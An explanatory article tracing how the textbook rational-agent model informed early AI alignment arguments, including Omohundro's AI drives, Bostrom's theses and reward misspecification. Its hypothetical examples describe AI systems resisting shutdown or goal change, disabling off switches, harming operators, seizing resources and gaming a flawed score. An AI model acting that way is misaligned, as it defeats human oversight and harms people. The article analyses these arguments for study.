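# How the Textbook Model of a Rational Agent Shaped Early Arguments About AI Alignment

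## The textbook picture of a rational agent

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence. It was first published in 1995 and has had four editions. Russell and Norvig organize the field around the rational agent, a system that acts to maximize its expected score on some measure of success. Economists had long used much the same idea to analyze how people choose under uncertainty, and the mathematics they built for it is called expected utility theory.

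AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Many early writers on the problem pictured an advanced AI as a textbook rational agent. They argued that such a system would pursue goals across many situations, protect itself and acquire resources along the way, and exploit any error in how its designers had specified the goal. Only some of these arguments require an agent that maximizes. Telling which ones do requires a clear understanding of the model and of two gaps it leaves open. The measure people write down can differ from what they want, and the finished system can pursue something other than that measure.

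### Agents and how to score them

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program might take in keystrokes and display text on a screen. A percept is what the sensors receive at a given moment, an action is what the agent does in response, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far.

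An agent can respond only to what it has perceived, so a table that lists its action for every possible percept sequence describes its behavior completely. In the third edition (2009), the chapter, still titled *Intelligent Agents*, calls this table the agent function. Writers on alignment mostly use the word policy for a similar idea, a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation.

The table describes an agent's behavior from the outside. The machine runs a program, which can look nothing like the table. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root key. The full table would pair every number with its root, but a program of a few lines produces the same behavior without containing a table. For chess, they estimate that the table would have about 35 to the power of 100 entries.

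A designer needs a performance measure to rank one policy above another. The measure scores the sequence of states that the environment passes through while the agent is at work. According to the third edition, a rational agent "should select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure", given its percepts so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The 1995 definition is almost the same, but refers to an "ideal" rational agent. What counts as rational therefore depends on the performance measure, what the agent has perceived, what it knew beforehand and which actions are open to it.

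That definition judges an action by its expected score, not its actual outcome. In the textbook's example, a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls from an airliner and crushes him. Crossing was still rational because he could not have foreseen the door. Crossing a busy road without looking would be irrational, even if he didn't perceive an approaching truck, because the risk is too high and looking first raises the expected score. The definition therefore makes gathering information part of rationality, so a designer doesn't have to add it as a separate instruction.

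### A world with two squares

The third edition applies the definition to a toy world with two squares, A on the left and B on the right, either of which may be dirty. A vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck. Sucking cleans a square, and a clean square stays clean. The cleaner's built-in knowledge includes the layout but not where the dirt is. The performance measure awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. *Intelligent Agents* examines a very simple policy, in which the cleaner sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

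If both squares start dirty and points are counted after each action, the cleaner sucks (one point), moves (one point), sucks again (two points), and then shuttles between two clean squares for the remaining 997 steps at two points each, for a total of 1,998 out of a maximum of 2,000. If only the other square is dirty at the start, the total is 1,999, and from the two remaining starting arrangements it is 2,000. With all four arrangements equally likely, the expected score is 1,999.25. No policy does better from any of the four, since the cleaner never delays a cleaning it could have done sooner, so the agent is rational. This is essentially the whole proof, which Russell and Norvig leave as an exercise.

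If the performance measure also subtracts one point for every move, a cleaner that starts with two dirty squares and keeps shuttling after both are clean finishes with 1,000 points. One that stopped after its second suck would finish with 1,997. To stop at the right moment, though, a cleaner has to keep a record that the other square is already clean, which an agent reacting only to its current percept cannot do. The first cleaner behaves as it did before, but the change in scoring has made it wasteful instead of rational. On this definition, an agent is rational only relative to a particular measure and environment.

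### From an outside standard to an inner function

In the two-square world, only the designer keeps score. The cleaner follows a few if-then rules and has no access to its score. This matches the 1995 chapter, where Russell and Norvig insist on "an objective performance measure imposed by some authority", meaning that outside observers define success and grade the agent by it. They consider self-assessment unreliable because some agents could not judge their own performance and others would fool themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted a prize they failed to win. In a footnote, they add that goals need not be represented inside the agent, because they only describe the measure by which people will judge the design. The chapter's first exercise is to explain how a performance measure differs from a utility function.

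Russell and Norvig describe a series of agent designs, each more flexible than the last. Their vacuum cleaner is a simple reflex agent, which follows fixed rules for reacting to what it currently senses. More elaborate agents keep an internal model of the parts of the world their sensors do not currently reach. A goal-based agent uses its model to look ahead and picks actions that lead to a state its designer has marked as the goal.

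The textbook's running example is an automated taxi. A reflex taxi brakes when the brake lights ahead come on. A goal-based taxi can infer from those lights that the car in front will slow down, and that only braking will avoid a collision. If it starts to rain, a single correction to the goal-based taxi's model of its brakes changes all the behavior that depends on them. The designer of the reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules. The goal-based taxi also needs only a new goal to drive to a different destination.

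But a goal doesn't distinguish between the many routes that get the taxi to its destination, some of which are faster or safer than others. A utility-based agent replaces the yes-or-no goal with a utility function, which gives each state a number. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 7 with probability 0.9, its expected utility is 6.8. Using expected utility lets the taxi trade speed against safety and weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one.

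The third edition then takes the step on which many later arguments depend. *Intelligent Agents* describes an agent's utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure", which puts the designer's standard for judging the agent inside the agent itself. According to the next sentence, an agent that maximizes its utility function will be rational by the performance measure, provided that the two agree. The definition of a rational agent doesn't include a method for making them agree, and the performance measure may itself be a poor one. Russell and Norvig's example is a cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again.

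AI researchers knew about this second gap before the textbook existed. Doyle's 1992 survey of what AI could take from economics, *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, distinguished an artificial agent's preferences from those of its designer and its users. Designers often presuppose that the agent's preferences match their own. Doyle wrote that the two can differ because the designer made an error, the implementation distorted the meaning, or the agent modified its preferences in light of experience. Designers may also want the preferences to differ, as when one person builds several agents to compete.

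Russell and Norvig offer the idea of an agent as a tool for analyzing systems, and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and everything else. An ordinary clock counts as an agent that nearly always does the right thing while perceiving nothing. A calculator that shows 4 after someone types 2 + 2 also counts as an agent, though describing it that way hardly helps anyone understand calculators. Russell and Norvig also stress that an agent can be rational without a built-in utility function, like the reflex cleaner of the two-square world, which "has no idea what its utility function is".

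The third edition's opening chapter, *Introduction*, concedes that perfect rationality takes too much computation to achieve in complicated environments, but keeps it as a starting point for analysis. Russell had taken a harsher view in 1995, the year of the first edition. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) called perfect rationality an inadequate foundation for AI because no real system can meet its demands. They proposed looking instead for the best program that a given machine can run.

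### The theorem behind the utility function

AI researchers took utility functions from economics, and economists took them from people who studied gambling. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) starts its quantitative history with the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who proposed acting to maximize the expected value of the outcome. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in that rule with an internal quantity, utility. This change explains why people will usually pay less than $5,000 for a ticket with an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, although its average payout is $5,000.

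Bernoulli took it for granted that utilities exist. In the twentieth century the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and then the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derived them from conditions on an agent's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 deals with preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability one. The theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences:

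- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in the place of A.

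For any agent that satisfies all four, there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes S₁ to Sₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

U(L) = p₁U(S₁) + p₂U(S₂) + … + pₙU(Sₙ).

The taxi shows why this works. Suppose a trip has three possible outcomes: arriving on time, with utility 1, arriving late, and crashing, with utility 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good as certainly arriving late. If that gamble is a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time and a 0.1 percent chance of crashing, arriving late has utility 0.999. Suppose the taxi can take a back road on which it is on time half the time, late the other half, and never crashes. Independence implies that replacing "late" with the equivalent gamble makes the back road no better or worse to the agent.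 The back road is therefore as good as a 99.95 percent chance of arriving on time and a 0.05 percent chance of crashing, which has utility 0.9995. A highway on which the taxi crashes once in 1,000 trips and is otherwise on time has utility 0.999, so the taxi takes the back road. Every route can be reduced in the same way to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that the agent can rank all the routes by that chance. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every choice unchanged.

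The theorem's conclusion is only as binding as its axioms. Russell and Song defend transitivity in *Rational Decisions*, the slides for a Berkeley course lecture, by describing an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that pays a cent for each swap around the circle until it has no money left. The case for completeness is weaker. Doyle notes that, together with transitivity, it ensures at least one rational choice from any finite set of options, which is convenient, but an agent without that guarantee would hardly be ruined. *Preferences and Utility*, a chapter section from a rival AI textbook, says that readers who do not accept the conclusion should ask which axiom they are willing to give up.

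The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't limit what the agent prefers. A vacuum cleaner that consistently preferred dirty floors would satisfy all four axioms and still perform badly, because its utility function would conflict with its designer's performance measure.

AI researchers were slow to take up any of this. According to the third edition's *Introduction*, they worked separately from economists for many years, partly because rational decisions looked too complex to compute. The historical notes to *Intelligent Agents* date the change to the mid-1980s and describe a 1988 textbook by the computer scientist Judea Pearl as probably the biggest single factor in the rapid shift toward utility-based agents in the 1990s. Russell and Norvig's first edition appeared in the middle of that shift. Russell now calls this approach, in which people supply a fixed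 objective and the machine optimizes it, the standard model.

### Three readings of "maximizes utility"

The phrase "maximizes utility" now has three meanings, and writers on AI switch easily between them. It can mean that an agent gets the highest possible expected score on a measure that somebody else applies. It can mean that an observer could describe the agent's choices as those of a maximizer, which is all that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves. Or it can mean that the agent's program contains a utility function, calculates the expected utility of each action and chooses the action with the highest. The table applies the three meanings to the reflex cleaner and to a utility-based cleaner whose programmer mistakenly wrote a function that rewards dirty floors.

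| Reading | What has to be true | Reflex cleaner | Utility-based cleaner with the wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the maximum | No other agent has a higher expected score on the outside measure | Yes | No |
| Describable as a maximizer | Some utility function fits its choices | Yes | Yes |
| Computes with utilities | The program holds a utility function and chooses by it | No | Yes |

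An agent can be rational without calculating expected utilities. Russell and Song state the theorem's conclusion as "behavior describable as maximization of expected utility", and they point out that a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe is rational without representing any utilities or probabilities. Doyle distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by calculating and comparing, from implicitly rational ones, which happen to be best and can come from a fixed rule. Doyle adds that AI designers normally prefer implicit rationality because they expect it to need less computation.

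The readings lead to different predictions once circumstances change. Suppose somebody adds a dirty third square to the right of B. The reflex cleaner keeps moving between A and B and never cleans the new square. A cleaner that computes with the correct utility function and has a model of the new layout cleans the third square, even though its designer never wrote a rule for it. Arguments about what an advanced AI would do in untested situations depend on this kind of flexibility. An author who has shown only that a system scores well, or that some utility function fits its past choices, still has to explain where the flexibility comes from.

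### Rewards, discounting and Markov decision processes

Most of the formal work on alignment uses a version of the model in which the agent acts repeatedly and each action changes what it can do next. The mathematician Richard Bellman formalized a class of such problems in 1957 under the name of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no difference. A reward function attaches a number to each state (in some versions, to each action in a state). A discount rate γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for every step that the agent has to wait for it. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value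 of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent passes through.

The two-square world fits this form. Let the reward be the number of clean squares after each action, let γ be 0.9, and drop the limit of 1,000 steps. A floor that is clean throughout is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which totals 20. The reflex cleaner, starting with two dirty squares, collects 1 + 0.9 and then two discounted points at every later step, for a total of 18.1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one when γ is 0.9 and about nine tenths when γ is 0.99, so the discount rate largely determines how far ahead an optimal agent plans.

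A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy by trying actions, receiving rewards, and adjusting, rather than by working out the best policy from a complete description of the process. Russell presents this as one instance of the standard model, in which the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor and the system learns a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. The third edition's account of learning agents traces the reward to a performance standard, using the example of a taxi that gets no tip after shaking up its passengers. The standard has to mark the missing tip as a bad result because a percept on its own is neither good nor bad. *Intelligent Agents* places that standard outside the agent, on the grounds that the agent must not be able to change it to suit its own behavior.

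The designer uses the reward function as a score to steer training, and training produces a policy. In the two-square world, that policy could be a table with four entries, one for each combination of location and dirt. The table would earn the maximum reward without containing any representation of the reward function. A larger system might learn to use something like the reward in its computations, or something else that correlated with the reward during training. The mathematics of Markov decision processes defines which policies are best, but it does not determine which of these kinds of system training will produce.

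## From rational agents to self-preservation and resource seeking, 2007–2014

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would rewrite itself into something close to the rational agent of economic theory, whether its designers had begun with neural networks, theorem provers or evolutionary algorithms. Such an agent would then guard its goals, resist shutdown and gather resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and meant only that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The best-known version of the argument is his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

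Four years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended similar conclusions in more general terms. The two arguments rest on different assumptions about the agent, though they are easy to confuse.

### From a goal to self-improvement

Omohundro presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He starts by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition does not include a utility function or place any conditions on the system's preferences.

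A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware as well as the outside world. Improving an algorithm takes resources once and helps with everything the system does afterwards. Suppose a chess program stops playing for a day to improve its search method, then wins 1 percent more games per day. It makes up for the lost day in 100 days. The change is well worth making if the program is likely to run for years, but not if its owner will retire it within a month.

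A careless change could also alter the system's goal, leaving it to work toward the wrong thing for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before modifying anything, and to state their goals explicitly. Designers may have left a goal implicit in an algorithm. Later versions of the system will make changes of their own, and they can serve the present goal reliably only if the present system has made it clear. A system with several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, must also decide how much of one to give up for another, and a utility function settles that. Omohundro argued that the agent would write this function itself, rather than receive it from a designer as in the textbook.

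Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent self-improvement with barriers. If designers locked a system out of its own code, it could build a second system to run the improved version. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it could leave the code alone and add a layer of new instructions on top. A system has reason to use these workarounds only if it does better by changing itself, and Salib (2026) rejects that premise in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. A risk that Omohundro himself identified gives Salib some support, since a system that can't check whether its successor will keep its goals has a reason not to create one.

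### Memphis, New York and Chicago

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from axioms, but nobody has to build an AI that obeys them. In a talk in San Francisco in September 2007, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it would be hard to argue that a system with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms. It is easier to argue that breaking them wastes resources. He therefore restated the theorem in terms of "vulnerabilities", situations in which an agent uses up resources and gains nothing by its own standards.

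His example in the Memphis talk has the same circular form as the one Russell and Song use to defend transitivity. An agent prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it drives to New York, then to Memphis, and then back to Chicago, each time moving to a city it likes better. If each leg costs $100 in fuel and the agent considers each move worth the price, it ends the circuit back in Chicago with $300 less and the same reason to set off again. If someone else sells the agent its rides, the circuit becomes a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher one than Chicago, and Chicago a higher one than Memphis.

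An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money too. Suppose it thinks a horse has a 60 percent chance of winning and also a 60 percent chance of not winning. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the horse wins, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar, whatever happens. Omohundro called such offers "Dutch bets", though philosophers usually say "Dutch book".

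Animals have inconsistencies of this kind too. Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would remove the habit only if such bumpers were common where the birds lived and bred. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses and repair them before anyone exploited them. According to the theorem, a system that removed all of them would behave as an expected utility maximizer.

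The driving example does not show how far a real system would go in removing its inconsistencies. It supports only one of the axioms, transitivity. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, and the argument does not determine which one the agent should reverse. An agent could also avoid the loss by noticing the circle and staying put. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro said that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. An agent could therefore tolerate some inconsistency indefinitely if it never expected to lose much from it.

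### The chess robot

Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot whose utility function counts the games of chess it wins. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) begins with roboticists' reassurance to nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that its operator will unplug it tonight, before the first win. Its expected total is then 900. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won five games, but would remove the risk and raise the expected total to 995, so a robot that maximizes expected wins disables the switch. If the operator is likely to keep trying, killing the operator can raise the expected total further, because the utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

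The robot would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well. A version with both goals would win fewer games of chess, and the robot evaluates the proposal with the utility function it has now. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. In the San Francisco talk, Omohundro took the example as far as a chess machine that sets out to build a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space. The robot eventually reached the press. A publisher's release for the journal version of the argument, on the newswire Cision, had the title *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*

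Ordinary chess programs don't do any of this, because they search only through legal moves on a board, none of which disables a switch. The robot in Omohundro's example searches for plans across a model of the world that includes itself, its power supply and its operator. Omohundro gave the robot this wider scope, which skill at chess alone would not provide.

In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, a 2012 book chapter, Omohundro used the example of a robot that has begun robbing people at cash machines to show the difficulty of adding missing prohibitions one at a time. Its designer gives it a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine. The robot still has a use for money, so it robs people just outside that limit. When the designer adds a rule against taking things by force, the robot hires somebody else to do it. Each rule blocks one plan but leaves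 in place the robot's reason for making such plans. The example doesn't prove that a better-chosen goal would fail in the same way, and Omohundro recommended building systems with cooperative goals.

The robot presumably stores its count of wins in memory. If its designers define utility as that stored number, the easiest way for the robot to raise its utility is to change the number and stop playing. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro proposed defining utility in terms of what happens in the world instead.

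Omohundro also admitted exceptions to the claim that agents protect their goals. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent deletes the parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is the most realistic. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the result to its rivals, because a threat deters better when they can see that the agent would carry it out. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to promises, bargaining and blackmail. The strategy works only if others can observe at least part of the utility function.

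### Agents with limited computation

In a 2012 chapter, Omohundro estimated that a perfectly rational agent with ten possible sensations, ten possible actions and 20 time steps would need about 2 × 10⁴¹ operations. He therefore considered what he called rationally shaped systems. A fully rational designer, or a process that acts like one, picks the best program that a limited machine can run, much as Russell and Subramanian had proposed in 1995. With very little computing power, the best program may simply repeat a single fixed action. As computing power increases, the best choice becomes a table of reflexes, then a program that learns, then one that plans, and eventually one that redesigns itself.

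Omohundro claimed that the drives apply to bounded systems "almost as strongly as to fully rational systems". His evidence is that insects with entirely preprogrammed behavior are expert at avoiding predators. But natural selection shaped insects for survival and reproduction, so their survival isn't just a means to an unrelated end such as winning at chess. The definition of a shaped system supports the claim better. If the designer foresees a threat and the machine has room for a suitable reflex, the best program will include that reflex whenever surviving the threat raises the expected score. The vacuum cleaner in the two-square world has the best possible program for that world, and it doesn't protect itself because nothing there threatens it. If it were put in a house where somebody might switch it off, it would carry on as before, as it did when a third square appeared. A shaped system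 therefore protects itself only against threats its designer foresaw, unless it can plan for itself.

Omohundro was also less certain about convergence than the 2008 abstract suggests. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), slides from his company Self-Aware Systems, labels as a conjecture the claim that self-improving minds approach the best mind their computing resources allow. The slides also propose making systems safe through "controlled irrationality", which means imposing constraints that a fully rational agent would not have.

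### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates two claims that the chess robot example combines. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. He claims that such agents are possible, and notes in a footnote that the thesis doesn't cover how easy it would be to give a real system a particular goal.

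The thesis depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers hold that a fully rational agent would reject certain goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his weeks around it.

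Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental values are useful as means across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

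Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often advance the goal later if it still exists. For software, which can copy itself, he considers preserving the goal more fundamental than survival. A program may lose little by being deleted if a copy with the same goal remains. He also lists reasons for an agent to change its goals, including two that Omohundro had mentioned, saving storage space and making credible commitments.

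Bostrom's argument doesn't require the axioms of utility theory, and he doesn't state them. He refers in passing to an agent's utility function, and one footnote discusses an expected utility maximizer, but his main argument is about what raises the chance of achieving a goal. A planner with somewhat inconsistent preferences could use the same reasoning.

Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about exploitable inconsistency. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom concludes that agents have no strong general reason to remove every probabilistic inconsistency. He is writing about beliefs, and Omohundro's three-cities example is about preferences, but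 in both cases the incentive to repair an inconsistency is only as large as the loss the agent expects from it. This weakens Omohundro's argument for how an agent becomes perfectly rational, but it doesn't affect the case for staying in operation and gathering resources.

### Economics and the textbook

Omohundro seems to have drawn directly on economics. In his talks of 2007 and 2008, he starts with von Neumann and names later theorists who extended von Neumann's theory to cases like horse races, where people disagree about the probabilities. He never mentions Russell and Norvig. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he writes that such systems converge on an architecture that originated in von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

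In these talks, Omohundro presented artificial intelligence as a field that applies the economists' theory. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described expected utility maximization and then said that much of AI deals with "implementing that prescription efficiently". A few weeks earlier, in San Francisco, he had said that most of the discipline worried about how to make rational decisions with a given utility function, and that the choice of function was now the critical issue. He was both fairly describing and criticizing what Russell later called the standard model.

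In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro wrote that rational economic behavior had become the foundation of modern AI and was "nicely described in the most widely used AI textbook", meaning Russell and Norvig's third edition. He also cited a 2005 monograph by Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents. In the next sentence, he credited the mathematics of rationality to von Neumann and Morgenstern. At Stanford in 2007, Omohundro had cited Hutter instead for a proof that one general algorithm runs within a factor of five of the fastest algorithm for any well-defined problem, once the problem is large enough.

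The chapter is good evidence that Omohundro thought the textbook and the economists were describing the same agent, but weak evidence that he took the idea from the textbook, since by then he had been making the argument from economics for five years. The textbook probably prepared AI researchers for his argument. Those who had learned to think of their field as the design of rational agents had little reason to find the economists' version foreign.

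Bostrom draws on the textbook even less. He cites it in a footnote about the value of information, which in formal models is how much an agent's expected results improve if it knows something before it decides. He credits Omohundro's "two pioneering papers" for convergent instrumental goals, but he dislikes the word "drive". He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

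Other writers of the period simply assumed a utility function. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* states as a premise that the AI it discusses has a "goal architecture realized by a utility function".

### What each step requires

The table separates the conclusions by the properties an agent must have for the reasoning to apply. Every row assumes that the agent can plan and that its model of the world includes itself.

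| Conclusion | What the reasoning needs | Maximization or a utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| It improves itself | A goal that many later actions will serve, and a gain larger than the cost | Neither |
| It removes inconsistencies | An expected loss larger than the cost of repair | Neither at the start; removing all of them produces a maximizer |
| It writes down a utility function | Self-modification, and competing goals to weigh against each other | The utility function is the result |
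| It protects its goals | A goal reaching into the future that a changed successor would neglect | Neither |
| It resists shutdown | A goal reaching into the future that depends on this agent's continued operation | Neither, though a maximizer reacts to smaller risks |
| It gathers some resources | A goal that more resources would advance | Neither |
| It gathers resources without limit | A benefit from each further unit that exceeds its cost | Maximization, or something close to it |

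In most rows, the time span of the goal matters more than the mathematics. If only the current game counts, the chess robot has no reason to resist being unplugged once that game is over. If all future games count, it has a reason to resist even if it doesn't assign numerical values to outcomes. But it may not act on that reason. A robot that accepts any plan with at least 800 expected wins could leave its switch alone, because it already expects 900. The maximizer disables the switch to gain another 95.

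Maximization makes the largest difference in the last row. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking the count. If one more check raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, a maximizer with no better option will carry it out, then gather more resources for further checks. A modest goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a maximizer will behave modestly. An agent that needed only 99 percent confidence would have stopped already. Bostrom limits the conclusion to agents that can acquire more resources with almost no effort, such as a superintelligence that has no rivals and can send self-copying probes into space. An agent with poor technology, or one that arrives after others have claimed everything, may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort.

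### Early objections

Omohundro's most widely repeated claim was that AIs without goals to the contrary would probably behave "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". The AI researcher Mark Waser objected in 2008 and later recounted the exchange in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014). He argued that an intelligent agent with enough foresight would see that ignoring everyone else's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He cited humans as proof that intelligence and cooperation go together. AI researcher Ben Goertzel's blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben* (2008), explains Waser's broader idea that cooperation is an attractor of social systems, meaning that societies without some cooperative norm are unlikely to last unless they adopt one.

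Like Omohundro, Waser reasons from an agent's goals to the best means of achieving them, and he concludes that the best means is to get along with others. That conclusion depends on whether the others can harm the agent, and Fox and Shulman (2010) challenged him on this point in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to kindness: an AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They found each of these either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately arranged for it. If an AI is too powerful for people to threaten, kindness is no longer useful to it.

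Waser answered that a diverse community outperforms a single powerful agent, so sociability eventually becomes the stronger drive whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. He conceded that a badly designed system could be "sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". That concession undercuts most of the original objection as it applies to safety, because people would have to live through the period before sociability became the stronger drive.

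Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the disagreement more precise. Whether an AI attacks depends on its chance of success and on the utility it expects from cooperation, a successful attack, and a failed attack. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy might get 0.99 from cooperating, so it would need a better than 99 percent chance of success before attacking made sense. An AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible might get only 0.01 from the share people would grant it, so a 2 percent chance would be enough. Both AIs have an instrumental reason to gather resources, but only the second is dangerous when success is far from certain. Shulman therefore suggested that, if reliably safe AI proves infeasible, people could lower the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to meet.

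In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel questioned how much the convergence thesis claims. He called Bostrom's reference to a "wide range" of goals and situations "somewhat weaselly" because it falls well short of nearly all the feasible ones. A value can be convergent in Bostrom's sense even if the systems people actually build won't pursue it. This is a fair objection to the wording. Bostrom's reasoning covers any capable planner whose goal extends far enough into the future, and it leaves open how many real systems will fit that description.

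## Rewards that differ from what designers want, 2000–2026

Russell and Norvig gave an early warning about badly chosen measures in a footnote to the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*. If designers score a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it cleans up, they wrote, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and earn a good score. The designers care about how clean the floor is, but weighing dirt is easier. By the third edition, the example had moved into the main text. The cleaner now dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again, and Russell and Norvig present this as rational behavior under such a measure.

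The two-square world has no action for dumping, so suppose we add one that puts dirt from the cleaner's bag onto the square where the cleaner stands. Both squares start dirty, the cleaner starts on A, and it runs for 1,000 steps. The "dirt collected" reward is one point each time the cleaner sucks up dirt. The "clean squares" reward is, as before, one point for each clean square after each action.

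| Policy | Dirt collected | Clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares, then shuttle between them | 2 | 1,998 |
| Suck and dump on A, and never visit B | 500 | 500 |
| Clean both squares, then dump and suck on B | 500 | 1,499 |

No policy can collect dirt more than 500 times, because after each success the cleaner must spend a step dumping or moving. The last two policies both reach this maximum, although one keeps the floor about three times as clean as the other. Without the dump action, the most dirt any cleaner can collect is 2, and the ordinary cleaner achieves that. The flawed measure did no harm until the cleaner could dump dirt, so a designer who tested it on the old model would have found nothing wrong.

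Russell and Norvig advise designers to base a performance measure on what they want in the environment rather than on how they think the agent should behave. This advice solves the problem of the dirt-dumping cleaner. It is harder to follow when nobody can directly observe what the designers want, and it doesn't cover how the score reaches an agent that learns from it.

### AIXI

The textbook keeps the performance standard out of the agent's reach, but an agent that learns from rewards has to receive them somehow. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent treats the reward as part of what the agent perceives. Hutter introduced this model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and later named it AIXI. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) cites Russell and Norvig for the view of AI as the design and study of intelligent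 agents.

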